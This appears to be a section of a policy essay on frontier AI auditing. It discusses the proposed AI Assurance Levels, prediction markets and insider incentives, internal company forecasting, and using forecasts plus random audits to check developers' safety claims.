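Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an audit should give.

- At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues described this in January 2026 as the best of current practice and recommend it as a minimum for all leading developers.
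- AAL-2 involves more confidential information, less reliance on the company's word and a wider view of risk across the organisation. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 take still less on trust. At AAL-4 auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Neither level is feasible yet.

Several people behind the proposal work for METR, Apollo or Transluce, which would all get more work if companies adopted it. The scale is still useful because it grades an audit by how much the auditor has to take on trust.

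METR's study of Anthropic has some features of AAL-2, including private data, interviews and attention to how the company works. But it covered only one risk, and AAL-2 calls for a broader assessment. Transluce's six-week pilot looks closer to AAL-1.

A public forecast falls below AAL-1, however accurate the forecaster is, because the levels describe how far someone has verified a company's claims and a forecaster hasn't verified any. If Anthropic wrote that its filters covered every conversation, a superforecaster could give that a 90% probability based on the company's record, while an auditor could check the settings. But the forecaster can also estimate next year's risk, which an auditor can't look up.

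Brundage and colleagues want each audit to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change. Forecasters could help by estimating how soon an audit will go out of date, for instance by giving the chance that a developer will release a more capable model or change its safeguards within three months.

### Paying employees to reveal what they know

If the best evidence is inside the company, a prediction market might reveal it. Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh (2026) argue for well-funded prediction markets on AI and for internal markets run by developers. The existing markets on safety levels attract about a dozen traders, who play for points. Real money would give people a reason to study the question, and anyone who knew more than the other traders would profit by moving the price towards the truth.

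A sponsor can fund such a market without knowing who will trade. In a design by Robin Hanson, an automated dealer offers to trade at every price, and a trader who moves the price of "yes" from p₀ to p₁ earns

b × ln(p₁/p₀)

if the event happens, where b is a number the sponsor chooses. If the price starts at 50%, the sponsor can lose at most b × ln 2. With b at $100,000 that is about $69,000. An employee who knew that a model had crossed a threshold could push the price from 50% to 95% and collect about $64,000. She would lose about $230,000 if the answer turned out to be no, so she would move the price that far only if she was nearly certain.

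The sponsor would in effect be paying her to break her employment contract. Insiders already bet on confidential information without a sponsor. In February 2026 Wired reported that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets, including Polymarket. Unusual Whales, a firm that analyses trading data, had noticed that 13 new accounts bet about $309,000 on the right outcome in the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser. The pattern is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that the accounts' owners worked for OpenAI.

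Platforms and regulators have since become stricter. Kalshi, an American exchange regulated by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, announced that same month that it had fined and suspended an editor for the YouTube star MrBeast for trading contracts about the channel. The commission's enforcement staff warned that misusing confidential information in this way can break federal law. In March Polymarket published rules against trading on stolen information, illegal tips, or events the trader can influence.

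The last rule would exclude most of the people whose forecasts would be useful in an audit. An employee who helps write a risk report can influence the risk level it declares, and might earn more from betting on that level than from reporting it honestly. The potential losses would deter other employees. Someone with $1 million in unvested shares and a 10% chance of being caught faces an expected loss of $100,000, more than the $64,000 she could win. Those who still traded would have little to lose or an unusual appetite for risk, and outsiders couldn't tell their trades from a manipulator's.

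If the rules work, the price in a public market on a developer's risk will reflect only public information, like an ordinary outside forecast. If they don't, the price may be more accurate, but the leaked information could help attackers or competitors. I think the audit should accept a market limited to public information and look for inside information elsewhere.

Internal markets avoid the leak because only employees trade, usually for prizes. Some evidence suggests they work. Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015) studied corporate prediction markets at Google, Ford and a third company, and found that the markets' forecasting errors were up to 25% smaller than those of the companies' own experts. But Google's market overestimated the chance of outcomes that would be good for the company, and a market inside an AI developer might likewise underestimate the developer's risk level.

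Anthropic would be well placed to try an internal prediction market. It shares the unredacted risk report with at least 200 employees, far more than the 16 who answered the survey on Opus 4.6. They could trade anonymously, state any probability and receive no messages asking them to reconsider. Even a simple scored poll would fix the fault in the survey that METR criticised most, the lack of any answer between 0% and 50%. The company could then show the results to the trustees and METR.

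A developer may prefer not to collect forecasts from its employees because they could end up in court, as S&P's internal documents did. For example, employees might put the chance that a model had crossed a threshold at 60% while the company publicly denied that it had.

### Forecasts that trigger audits

Forecasts are faster and cheaper than audits but can't verify a developer's claims, so proponents suggest combining the two. Forecasters would estimate what an auditor would find about each claim. If their estimate differed widely from the claim, an auditor would investigate, and the finding would show how accurate the forecast was.

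Under Anthropic's policy, the trustees could already cite a gap between the forecasts and the company's own report when requesting a review. Suppose Anthropic states that AI has not doubled its rate of progress, and forecasters give a 60% chance that METR would find it has. The trustees ask for a review, and the forecasters are scored against METR's finding, so they no longer have to predict what the company will admit.

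But the gap has to appear, and in this case it probably wouldn't have. The two people who forecast a similar threshold on Metaculus in 2025 expected Anthropic to report crossing it in February 2028, whereas METR thinks Anthropic may have crossed its threshold by July 2026. A gap also can't appear over something nobody outside suspects, such as weapons filters that were off for contractors' conversations.

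The arrangement therefore also needs some random audits, like the surprise second measurements in Gujarat. If developers make 30 claims in a year and forecasts flag six, three of the other 24 might still be false. Auditors who check the six flagged claims and a random four of the rest would have a 44% chance of finding at least one of those three. Without random checks, forecasters would also be scored only on claims they had disputed, which would bias their record.

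METR spent about 27 person-weeks auditing one risk at one company. Ten audits of that size a year would occupy five people full time, and all 30 would occupy about 16. Few people have the skills, and each person given access adds another way for secrets to leak. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key to public models, though it believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive.

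Delay makes the results less useful. METR published its review of the August report on 5 November. The review assessed Anthropic's models as they stood 113 days earlier, and Anthropic had released newer ones by then. OpenAI wants to fix problems before publication, which would add to the delay. It would also complicate scoring, because the final report might show no fault where forecasters had correctly predicted one. The forecast question should therefore be about the state of affairs on the day the audit began.

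Auditors may not reach a yes-or-no answer either. METR's findings would not have settled a question on whether Anthropic had doubled its rate of progress, because they gave an estimate of 1.9, an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 and the word "plausible". The auditor could instead state a probability, and the organisers could score forecasts against it. If METR had said 45%, a forecaster who said 40% would get an expected Brier score of 0.25 and one who said 10% would get 0.37, where lower is better. Forecasters would do best by giving the probability they expected METR to reach.

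Redaction is the hardest problem to design around. When the company has removed most of the evidence, forecasters can learn from a verdict that they were wrong, but not why. Some verdicts may never become public, since Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. The Safety and Security Committee will see those results and could score the forecasts in private. It could release an average score over many questions, but not the score of a single forecast, because a Brier score of 0.09 for someone who said 70% reveals that the answer was yes.
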